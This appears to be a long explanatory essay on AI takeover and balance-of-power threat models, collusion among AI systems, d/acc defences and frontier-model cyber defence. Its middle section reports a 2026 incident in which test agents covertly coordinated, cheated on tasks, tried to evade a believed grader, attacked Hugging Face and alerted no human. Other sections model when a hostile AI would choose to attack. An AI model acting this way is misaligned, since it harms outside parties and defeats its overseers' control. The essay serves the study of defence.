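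An attacker with 20 times the defenders' efficiency would beat any one of them but lose to any three acting together. But if it captures one defender's chips, it has 10.9 per cent of the hardware and a strength of 218, against 89 for the remaining nine combined. In this example, any attacker efficient enough to defeat one defender and capture its chips can then defeat all the others at once, so the defenders have to combine before the first of them is defeated.

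If we treat capability as efficiency, we can apply the lags from the previous calculations to this example. When capability doubles every four months, the attacker needs to be 13 months ahead to match a single defender and more than two years ahead to match all ten. When it doubles every month, a four-month lead makes the attacker 16 times as efficient, which is enough to defeat the defenders one at a time. A seven-month lead makes it 128 times as efficient, which is enough to defeat the whole coalition.

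The example is crude. The owners of the buildings that house captured chips may be able to cut the power, and extra thinking doesn't fully translate into extra strength when a plan depends on physical work. On the other hand, the example leaves out the difficulty of cooperating. Ten companies would have to agree on who the enemy is, share secrets with competitors and let somebody coordinate their systems.

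In multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, a bigger empire grows faster, so whoever is ahead would eventually win if the others did nothing. Human players usually respond by forming an alliance against the leader, which can keep the game balanced for a long time. This works partly because players can see who is ahead and talk to each other easily. AI companies may be unable to do either, and a leader that sees an alliance forming has a reason to attack early.

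### When a leader would choose to attack

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this choice in a series of models, starting from the inequality *A* < *L* + *D*. In the simple model, a single winner is certain if either the lag (*L*) or the defence time (*D*) alone is longer than the attack time (*A*). In one example, they suppose that lags last for months while attacks and defences take days. They then assign probabilities to the possible orderings of the three times and get a chance of at least 92 per cent that one system wins. Epoch's lags of several months would fit that example. A four-month lag, though short for a company selling software, would be very long for a defender facing an attack that takes a week to prepare. No current model is known to be capable of such an attack, so the comparison applies only if lags are still this long when a model becomes capable of one.

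The simple model assumes that the leader always attacks. In the next version, it attacks only if the expected value is higher than that of leaving its rival alone. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds, and let *W*, *F* and *N* be the values it places on winning, failing and not attacking. It attacks if

*p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*)

An AI that values winning at 100, not attacking at 50 and failing at 0 will attack when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If the survivors would punish a failed attack so severely that failing is worth −400, it needs a chance above 90 per cent. If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. Rivals can therefore deter an attack they might not be able to stop, as long as enough of them would survive to retaliate. A defender should nearly always prepare, because an unnecessary defence wastes some resources,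 while the loss from an undefended attack is permanent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let both systems choose between attacking and defending. The leader had a head start on its own defence, so the follower's attack works only if *L* + *A* < *D*. The follower also risks destruction while it prepares, so it will rarely attack. They argue that the leader usually will, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence, with a hostile rival in both cases. This is hard to reconcile with severe punishment for failed attacks, which, if credible, could make defending much better for the leader than attacking and failing.

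A leader may also not know that it is the leader. Suppose a system is sure that it and its rival are six months apart but thinks either is equally likely to be ahead, and that attack and defence each take one month. Its attack would succeed if it is ahead and fail if it is behind, so its chance of success is no better than a half. It also has an urgent reason to defend itself, because if it is behind, its rival may already be attacking.

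Additional rivals also make it harder for one system to rule alone, because a system trying to do so has to defeat every one of them and must divide its resources between the attacks. If each rival independently has a 20 per cent chance of having a defence ready, an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding a single rival undefended, but only an 11 per cent chance of finding all ten undefended if there are ten. Rivals that run the same software aren't independent, since a single flaw could expose them all.

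These results suggest that secrecy might help to keep the peace, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend making AI systems less certain of their rivals' abilities. Political scientists often argue the opposite about states. Two states that know each other's strength can agree to roughly the terms a war would have produced, without fighting. The disagreement comes from the models' assumption that AI systems won't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength, and that a leader would still gain by attacking after its rival had made concessions. If AI systems could make agreements that neither side could break, bargaining would become possible and secrecy might do more harm than good.

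They also recommend giving defenders a head start through software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws, limiting every project's access to resources, and building AI systems whose goals offer little extra reward for taking over everything. They are less sure about encouraging more projects, which would shorten the lags and give any attacker more rivals to defeat, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems at all, or to find and disable the dangerous ones. Even a lasting balance of power could go badly if the AI systems kept fighting each other and killed human bystanders.

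## Whether many AI systems would act as independent defenders

A balance of power protects people only if enough AI systems oppose a hostile one on people's behalf. Nobody can test whether superintelligent systems would do this, but in July 2026 a large group of AI agents met without their developer's permission, and outside investigators studied what they did.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

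Many writers on AI safety have assumed that several superintelligent systems would collude and therefore be no safer than one. In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected that he had never seen an explicit argument for this. He claims only that developers can arrange AI systems so that they won't collude.

Suppose a government wants a superintelligent system to design a defence against computer viruses, but trusts none of the systems it has. Under Drexler's scheme, it asks several systems with different training and different information for designs. Other systems then check the designs for faults. Each system sees only the material it needs, keeps no memory of earlier questions and can send messages only through a few channels. If a system hides a flaw in its design, the flaw goes undetected only if every critic misses it or chooses not to report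 it, and the system has no good way to find out which critics would cooperate.

The more AI systems a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret, provided that one disclosure is enough to stop it and each member acts independently. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the plot, it stays secret 36 per cent of the time with 20 members and 0.6 per cent of the time with 100. Collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they have similar histories and goals, when they can talk freely and deal with one another repeatedly, and when the plan can survive a few defections. Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to avoid most of these conditions, because varied systems and independent critics also give more reliable answers.

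His scheme is meant for systems that answer questions for one careful owner, who must be able to control what information each system has and whom it can reach. In a balance of power among rival companies, nobody designs the whole arrangement. The systems would probably trade and negotiate over the internet, where it is hard to limit the information they exchange.

### Terms that leave people out

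Yudkowsky replied that if 20 systems far cleverer than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it would be naive to expect betrayal just because their designers had planned for it. The systems could cooperate without sharing any goals. Suppose two AI systems want to fill the galaxy with different things. While people are in charge, they may switch both systems off, leaving each with nothing. If the two overthrow humanity and toss a coin for the galaxy, each has an even chance of getting everything it wants. A system would prefer to lose along with its rival only if their goals were nearly exact opposites.

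People could try to offer one of the systems a better deal. Let *q* be the chance that the plot succeeds and *s* the share the system would then receive. Let *r* be the share that people offer for exposing the plot, and *t* the chance that they keep their promise. If the system cares only about its expected share, informing pays when

*tr* > *qs*

If two AI systems plot to take everything and split it equally, and the plot has a 40 per cent chance of success, it is worth an expected fifth of everything to each. An offer of a quarter of everything for informing on the plot is worth more than that if a system is 90 per cent sure of receiving it, but not if it is only 50 per cent sure. People can also make informing more attractive by making plots less likely to succeed.

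Yudkowsky doubted that people could take part in such bargains. He expects highly capable systems to predict each other well enough to make reliable agreements, but people can't see into an AI well enough to know whether it will keep its side. If they could, he argued, they could make a deal with a single AI and wouldn't need several to watch each other.

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked how they could stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that they could help people build physical defences before the strongest systems arrive. His case therefore depends on people using that time and keeping the systems separate throughout it. Yudkowsky's depends on the systems being able to find and trust each other despite the barriers between them, and on people having too little to offer them.

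Other participants in the debate thought that AI systems with unrelated goals would have no more reason to ally with each other than with people. If even a few systems partly shared human values, they could build a coalition around those values, while their opponents would be united only by convenience. This is plausible while people still control something worth having, since a coalition has little reason to admit a partner who contributes nothing.

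### A battle royale among AIs

Another argument is that rival AI systems would expose one another early, because an AI seeking sole control of the world is threatened by every other AI with the same goal. It is also threatened by its own next version, since its developer may change its goals. Waiting makes such an AI stronger but also gives it more competitors.

Let *P* be the chance that an AI could defeat humanity if it attacked now, and *N* the number of AI systems, itself included, that would then fight over the result on equal terms. Its chance of ending up in control is

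*P*/*N*

Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity, *P*, starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while the number of competing AIs including itself, *N*, starts at 1 and grows by half every year. To maximise its chance of final victory, the AI should wait between six and seven years, when it is sure to defeat humanity and has about a 7 per cent chance of also beating its rivals. If the two growth rates are swapped, its chance of final victory falls from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent in four years, so it should attack immediately. If many AIs were in that position, many would make attacks that were bound to fail, giving people plenty of warning. The AIs would also have reasons to inform on one another, and if one came close to winning, the rest would want to help people stop it.

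However, betrayal isn't always the best choice. In one version of the argument, two systems that keep cooperating get 50 points each, and a system that strikes first while the other waits gets 51. If striking first were worth 49, neither would gain by breaking the truce. The argument also assumes that every system wants everything. Systems that would settle for half the galaxy could agree to divide it instead of fighting a war.

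### When a thousand copies fail as one

Even loyal defenders may be less useful than their number suggests. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw disables all of them at once, and that otherwise each fails independently half the time. If *c* is the chance of the shared flaw, *f* the chance of a separate failure and *n* the number of defenders, then the chance that all of them fail is

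*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*ⁿ

The chance that every defender fails is 52.5 per cent with one defender and 5.1 per cent with ten. With a thousand it is still about 5 per cent, because the additional 990 have the same flaw as the first ten. Adding one defender without that flaw to the ten would lower the chance more than adding the 990.

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so an input that deceives one will often deceive the others. Separately trained models can share flaws too, because their training data overlap. Drexler accepts the point about copies and says that for some purposes a system should treat copies as a single source of information.

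### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

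Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Because the records were so long, they had to leave most of the reading to AI systems, which makes the finer details less certain than the overall picture.

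Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. One of them posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon began working together on ways to cheat. Within hours they knew how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed an automated grader would read their records and reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, apparently because they had all drawn the same wrong conclusion from a research paper about the test.

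This search led them to Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more than the interest in the grader. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack still gave the agents control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copies of four private code repositories.

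### What the other agents did

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Some agents set limits. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan, and the first agent obeyed.

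No agent alerted a human. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered it. They dropped the idea because reporting wasn't their task or because they saw no easy way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none did would have been less than one in a thousand. So either each agent's chance was far below 1 per cent or the agents weren't independent, and both are likely. About 95 per cent of them ran the same internal research model. OpenAI found that copies of this model had sometimes improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had reinforced the habit.

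The remaining 5 per cent or so ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, though it had fewer safeguards in this test. These agents also joined the board and the attack. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to get back into OpenAI's systems. Running different models was not enough to make the agents oppose one another, at least when the models came from one developer.

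Cooperation also became more sophisticated without anyone planning it. Agents became coordinators and recruiters, and recruiters persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so others could check who had written a message. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's view that AI systems can find ways to trust each other, although the agents also overwrote each other's work and sometimes ignored agreed rules.

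### Who noticed

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the break-in, and disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. By then most of the agents had stopped. A large group, including the main coordinators, had stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why.

OpenAI was slower. According to its technical report, the first notes between agents dated from May, and by late that month one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier round of the same test, but they decided not to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, so they paused the tests and made repairs. When testing resumed on 7 July, the managers responsible for security still didn't know how significant the communication between agents was. A new alert came on 19 July,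 and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. That was nine days after the break-in and about ten weeks after the first notes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier episodes as warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on.

People and conventional security tools discovered the attack without help from any of the agents. A defence that relies on AI systems to report each other would have failed here, even though at least one agent had recognised the attack as malicious.

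### How far the case reaches

The conditions in July were close to the ones that Drexler expects to produce collusion:

| Condition | Collusion is harder with | In the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | many | about 1,200 |
| Similarity | different training and goals | about 95 per cent ran one model |
| Communication | few, controlled channels | restricted by design, open in practice |
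| Dealings | single decisions | several days of contact |
| A defector | ruins the plan | made no difference |

The defenders' only advantage was having more agents, and it didn't help. The case therefore does little to weaken Drexler's argument about diverse systems, but it casts more doubt on his assumption that developers can control communication, because OpenAI had intended to do so.

It was also a weak test of the battle royale argument. The agents had separate tasks and nothing to gain from one another's failure. They weren't superintelligent, and no one had asked them to guard Hugging Face or given them an obvious way to report a problem. They also came from one developer, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether a Google system would report an Anthropic one. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, which suggests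 that the habit isn't limited to OpenAI's agents. A better test would give systems from several developers opposing tasks, a way to contact a person and a reward for accurate reports.

An AI system's behavior may depend heavily on the job it has. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI had a second model review the agents' actions and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run tested. Instructions and software like those in OpenAI's public products also made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. Copies can evidently share a good change as easily as a flaw. However, these are OpenAI's own results, and the company knew what it was looking for.

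The investigators had a less encouraging experience when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, because it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the behaviour might be less concerning because the other agents had approved it. Wijk and colleagues caught no reviewer lying but couldn't rule it out.

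One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the episode "a major warning shot". The warning came early enough for people to respond, as the battle royale argument predicts, but it came through an accident of testing and not because rivals exposed each other.

### Peace without people

AI systems could also reject a hostile attacker, keep the peace for centuries and still leave people with no say. They might settle disputes faster than any parliament could follow, in terms that no person understood. People would approve the agreements at first and later only be told about them. Nobody would have attacked humanity, so no defender would have had a reason to act. This resembles Buterin's worry that people would end up as pets.

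The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should care less about whether AI systems share their values and more about whether they share their laws. Most people already live among strangers with different values, and rely on property and contract law to protect them. His best-known example is retired people, who own a great deal. Younger people don't rob them, partly because a society that allowed this would make everyone's property less safe. AI systems that trade with each other would need similar rules. If they seized people's property, weaker AI systems would have to wonder whether their own would be seized too.

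Respecting human property might also cost AI systems little. If people's share of the world's wealth fell to 1 per cent while total wealth grew a thousandfold, people would on average be ten times richer. They could live well even if they couldn't compete with AI systems at anything.

Hanson's argument works best if the AI systems can't easily make an exception for humans. European states often respected each other's property while taking land from the peoples they colonised, and their own citizens didn't conclude that they would be next. The line between humans and AI systems would be at least as easy to draw. If the systems can make reliable agreements with each other, as Yudkowsky expects, they may not need a general rule that also covers humans. Retired people today have protections besides property law, since they can vote and many of the people who enforce the law are their children.

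## Defensive technology that does not depend on matching the attacker

People who can't count on AI systems to defend them may still be able to make the world harder to attack. Buterin's model is Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it from larger neighbours. According to a summary of his argument by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the mountains also made it hard for the Swiss regions to attack one another, which helped keep political power local. With d/acc, he wants to create technology that protects people as the mountains did, even if the attacker is stronger and no friendly AI is in charge.

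In *d/acc*, the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration. Buterin (2025) justifies the combination by describing what happens when one part is missing. If people spread technology widely without favouring defence, everyone stays open to attack until a protector takes over permanently. If a central authority runs the defence, the defence fails when that authority is the threat. If people try to stay safe by halting technology, whoever cheats gets ahead.

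Buterin has debated d/acc with critics on both sides. In August 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, a podcast host who favours pausing AI development. In March 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded Extropic and promotes "effective accelerationism" under the name Beff Jezos. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Verdon as wanting progress as fast as possible, and Buterin as wanting to accelerate more carefully so that power doesn't become concentrated and people don't lose control.

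Buterin divides defence into four fields. Large-scale physical defence includes anti-missile systems, but he thinks resilient infrastructure deserves more attention, because broken supply chains would probably kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and initial radiation. Biological defence protects against pandemics, and cyber defence protects computers against break-ins. Information defence deals with threats such as propaganda and scams, where people may disagree about who the attacker is. He matches the last three fields to a plague, hacking and persuasion, which are ways an AI might take over the world. Biological defence is the easiest of these to quantify.

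### Pushing an epidemic below one

In one of Buterin's examples, each infected person infects 18 others, about as many as measles at its worst in a population without immunity. Air filtering alone might halve that to 9. This would still be a catastrophe, because an epidemic dies out only when each case leads to less than one new case on average. If *R* is the number of people each case infects, then after *n* independent measures that each halve it

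*R* = 18/2ⁿ

Four halvings leave 1.125, which is still too many. Five leave about 0.56.

A standard model shows what happens in between. If everyone mixes with everyone else, recovery brings immunity and nobody changes their behaviour, then the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

The last column of the table assumes that 12 days pass between one case and the cases it causes, roughly as with measles.

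| Halvings | People infected by each case | Share eventually infected | Time from one case to a million new cases per 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | nearly everyone | 8 weeks |
| 1 | 9 | nearly everyone | 11 weeks |
| 2 | 4.5 | 99% | 16 weeks |
| 3 | 2.25 | 85% | 29 weeks |
| 4 | 1.125 | 21% | almost 4 years |
| 5 | 0.56 | close to zero | never |

The first two halvings save hardly anyone by themselves, though they give people a few more weeks to prepare. The fourth and fifth account for most of the people saved. With five halvings, each case brought in from outside leads to only about 2.3 cases in total, including itself.

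An AI could also release more than one disease. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a hostile AI spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, silently infects almost everyone, and then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. After three halvings, any one such disease would miss 15 per cent of the world, or more than a billion people. But if twelve of them spread independently, fewer than one person on average would escape all twelve. With four halvings, about 450 million people would escape them all, and with five, nearly everyone would. In practice, more people would survive than these estimates, because those who escape one disease, such as people on remote islands, would tend to escape the others too.

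In his response to the scenario, Buterin guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, prompt testing and quarantine threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system of the airways 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says it would be enough to stop even measles. But if each case would otherwise infect 18 people, an 18-fold cut leaves exactly one new infection per case, with no margin for error. A tenfold cut leaves 1.8, and about 73 per cent of an unprotected population would still catch the disease.

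An engineered disease might spread more easily than measles. Each time the attacker doubles *R*, the defenders need to halve transmission only one more time, but it is difficult to find enough ways to do so.

### What the layers can contribute

Filters and ultraviolet lamps both clean the air, and their effects add instead of multiplying. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour, counting filters and lamps as extra ventilation. A room with two air changes per hour needs equipment equivalent to two more to halve the virus. Halving it again takes another four, and halving it five times takes a total of 64 air changes per hour. Buterin's fourfold cut would need eight air changes per hour wherever people now have two.

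In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates the skin, in a room-sized laboratory chamber with three air changes per hour. Five lamps cut the airborne bacteria by a further 98.4 per cent, or a factor of about 62, which is equivalent to adding 184 air changes per hour.

But lamps only help where someone has installed them. If a share *c* of infections happens in rooms with lamps, and the lamps cut those infections by a factor of *k*, then *R* falls to

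*R*((1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law applied to disease. With *R* at 18 and *k* at 62, lamps that cover half of all infections bring *R* down to about 9, and lamps that cover 90 per cent bring it down to 2.1. To stop the disease on their own, they would have to cover 96 per cent. That is probably impossible, because people infect each other at home and at close range, where the virus can reach the next person before the lamps destroy it. Few buildings have these lamps today.

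Masks are cheap and portable, but getting people to wear them is hard. In 2022 Jason Abaluck and colleagues published a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, in which a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. Confirmed symptomatic Covid cases fell by only about 9 per cent. The trial measured the effect of the campaign, so the effect of a mask on someone who always wears it could be much larger.

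Buterin tries to avoid this problem in a story set in 2042. People carry pocket air testers, wear a mask only when the tester beeps, and stay at home if they test positive. Only 60 per cent of them comply, but the epidemic disappears within two months. If those who comply infect nobody and the rest behave as before, this cuts *R* by a factor of 2.5. For the epidemic to die out, air filtering and other measures must already have brought *R* below 2.5, which would be a sevenfold cut for a disease with an initial *R* of 18.

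Testers like these depend on someone having identified the disease. The usual method, PCR, copies genetic sequences that are already known, so it can miss a new virus. Sequencing the genetic material in air or sewage can reveal one. Many countries began to monitor sewage during the Covid pandemic, mostly for known diseases. Air filters work even if nobody knows there is an epidemic, which would matter a lot against a disease designed to spread without symptoms.

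A vaccine can stop an epidemic on its own if it arrives in time. If each infected person initially infects 18 others, the disease dies out once 94 per cent of people are immune. Two doses of the measles vaccine protect about 97 per cent of recipients, so about 97 per cent of the population would have to take a vaccine that effective. Researchers developed the first Covid vaccines within a year. That would be too late in the first three rows of the table but might be in time in the fifth. In the 2042 story, open-source instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are ready within weeks.

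All of this costs money, and those who pay get only part of the benefit. A shop owner who buys a good air filter mostly protects customers from one another. Buterin therefore wants better ways to fund such projects as public goods. He also complains that the leading vaccine projects are proprietary, which makes it harder for the public to trust them. Some private money is available. In 2024 Wiblin announced a programme by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First for founders of defensive technology companies, with an option to invest $250,000 in each, but equipping the world's buildings would cost vastly more.

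### When more spending favours the defender

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that biology and critical infrastructure favour the attacker. A pathogen can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure. Power grids and water systems often run on old software, and operators can't easily shut them down for repairs.

This may be true now and false later. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, the growth can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. Hidden software flaws, which favour the attacker when budgets are small, show where the balance turns. If a program has *N* flaws and each side has a chance *p* of finding any given one, the attacker alone finds, on average,

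*Np*(1 − *p*)

of these. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 1 per cent of them, the attacker has about one usable flaw. If each side finds half, the attacker has 25. If each finds 99 per cent, it is back to one, and at 99.9 per cent the average is only 0.1. A world that is halfway through improving its defences can therefore be more dangerous than one that has barely started, provided the attacker improves at the same rate.

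Whether biology follows the same curve depends on the defence. If defenders need a new vaccine for every pathogen, an attacker who can design many pathogens will probably stay ahead. Clean air protects against nearly every airborne pathogen, so defenders can eventually finish building that defence, and an attacker who designs a hundredth airborne disease gains little. This is a good reason to put general defences first. Hendrycks and his co-authors could be right about the next few years even if Buterin is right about the eventual balance.

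In the interview with Wiblin, Buterin added that defenders can survive an attacker's advantage in one field, because stronger defences in others can compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, for example, but he wasn't sure that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This works only if the attacker has to succeed in several fields. Secure software wouldn't stop an attacker who could win with a plague alone. If plague, hacking and persuasion could each win the contest alone, and each defence independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be 73 per cent.

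### Persuasion is easier to measure than protection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, pointed out a problem specific to information defence. Manipulating a person is a straightforward optimisation problem, because an AI that wants people to join a movement can count how many join and do more of whatever worked. An AI that protects people from manipulation has to distinguish it from useful information, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the difference. For example, someone who changes her mind after a long talk with a chatbot may have been deceived or may have learned something.

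He raised this objection to d/acc along with a worry about decentralisation. Companies stop growing partly because large groups of people are hard to coordinate. Copies of one AI system would be much easier to coordinate, so they could profitably run far larger parts of the economy. AI would then favour the attacker in one field and work against decentralisation in general.

Buterin hopes for an internet with many separate communities, so that no one can persuade everybody at once. He also wants each person to have a loyal AI on their own device that helps them resist persuasion. He mentions Message Checker, an app in Taiwan that scans messages on the user's phone. Protection from scams would be a natural first market. Wei Dai's problem is less severe there because a developer can count the money victims lose, while political persuasion has no such measure. Buterin admits that getting everyone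 to use these tools would be very difficult in the few years of the *AI 2027* timeline. He argues that it might be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AI systems.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario's bad ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. Yudkowsky objected by asking where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, meaning delusions that chatbots encourage, and why nobody had built it before people needed it. His example suggests that people tend to build defences late even when the technology isn't the obstacle, though it doesn't show that such a defence is impossible.

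### Who would build the defences in time

Buterin calls lack of time the most compelling objection to his original essay. People might build all these defences in half a century, but AI as capable as people might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. He accepts that speeding up defence wouldn't be enough then, and considers two ways to slow the danger: a mechanism for pausing AI hardware, and legal liability.

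One of Buterin's proposals is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company that makes DNA to order would then have a strong reason to secure its machines against all intruders, including AIs, no matter who built them. However, liability gives little protection against armed forces, which governments usually exempt from such rules and which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster.

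Buterin also objects that only the leading AI gains new powers in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer by 2029, and a year later the strongest AI is covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Buterin argues that in such a world the second-strongest AI could surely install some sensors, lamps and filters. He says this holds only if the leading AI does not control everyone's physical security, cannot disable all their defences at once by hacking, and has not persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves.

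Kokotajlo doubts that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist. He expects that by then the leading company would have merged with its rivals or driven them out of business, and that even a competitor only six months behind would probably lose. The alignment researcher Abram Demski added in the same discussion that the new defensive technologies would have to come from AI systems, and in the scenario the best of those systems are all allied against humanity. If a defensive technology threatened their plans, they could produce a bad version of it or not invent it at all.

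Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, was more hopeful. He thought a six-month lag would matter little if both the defences and a takeover required physical infrastructure that takes years to build. He also suggested that the company could check for sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage.

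Kokotajlo replied that people would never agree on what such an omission meant. He compared the AI to OpenAI, which could do much more to prevent a concentration of power, though few people treat its failure to do so as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought a company's staff would have more influence over their own AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed for a company united in distrusting its AI, but he had imagined one whose leaders trusted it.

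Sabotage is a much greater danger for some defences than for others. Buterin's more ambitious ideas include a wearable device that would print medicines and inject them into its owner, who would have to trust whichever AI designed it. Engineers already understand filters and lamps and can test them without AI. If people installed them before AI systems became much more capable than their owners, a hostile AI would have to disable them or find a way around them.

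### Deterring an attack that might fail

Buterin wants d/acc to make a superintelligence's attack likely enough to fail, at least in part, that an AI in a comfortable position would prefer not to try. He calls this "a bar much lower than clean victory". He expects a biological war with a superintelligence to be extremely dangerous unless people move their minds into robots.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, whether defences deter an AI from attacking depends partly on how much it values its present position. Suppose an AI values winning at 100 and failing at 0. If it already does well out of the existing order and values its present position at 90, it will attack only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. Defences that lower that chance from 99 to 85 per cent would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed. But if its developers are about to replace it and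 it values its present position at only 10, it will attack if its chance is above 10 per cent, so the same defences would not deter it.

*AI 2027* describes a simple attack to save space, and Kokotajlo conceded that a real one would probably be messier. He still thought humanity's position would be grim once the first superintelligence was hostile and had the trust of both its developer and the US government. He disagreed with Buterin's slogan that defenders should "armor the sheep" more than they "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body armour for everyone isn't practical, and that for the same reason it is more important to make sure the most powerful AI systems are never hostile.

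Some attacks would also get past every layer described here. Buterin names mosquito-sized drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise). He thinks neither would bring the sudden, complete victory in the scenario, and that it is easier to see how people could defend themselves with similar means. Against drones, they would probably need drones of their own, which would again give an advantage to the side with the better AI.

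## Cyber defence with frontier models in 2026

Computer security is the one field where attackers and defenders both already use strong AI, so it is the closest thing to a live test of whether defenders can keep up. In 2026 it also became a kind of experiment, because Anthropic and OpenAI gave vetted defenders access to models withheld from the general public.

An attacker needs one usable flaw in a program and a working way to take advantage of it (an exploit). A defender can find the same flaw first, but users aren't protected until they install a patch. Before they can do that, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the program's maintainers and write the patch. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it can be worse off than before.

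### Giving defenders the model first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could look for flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

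Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own search of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Across both groups, more than 33,000 flaws were of high or critical severity.

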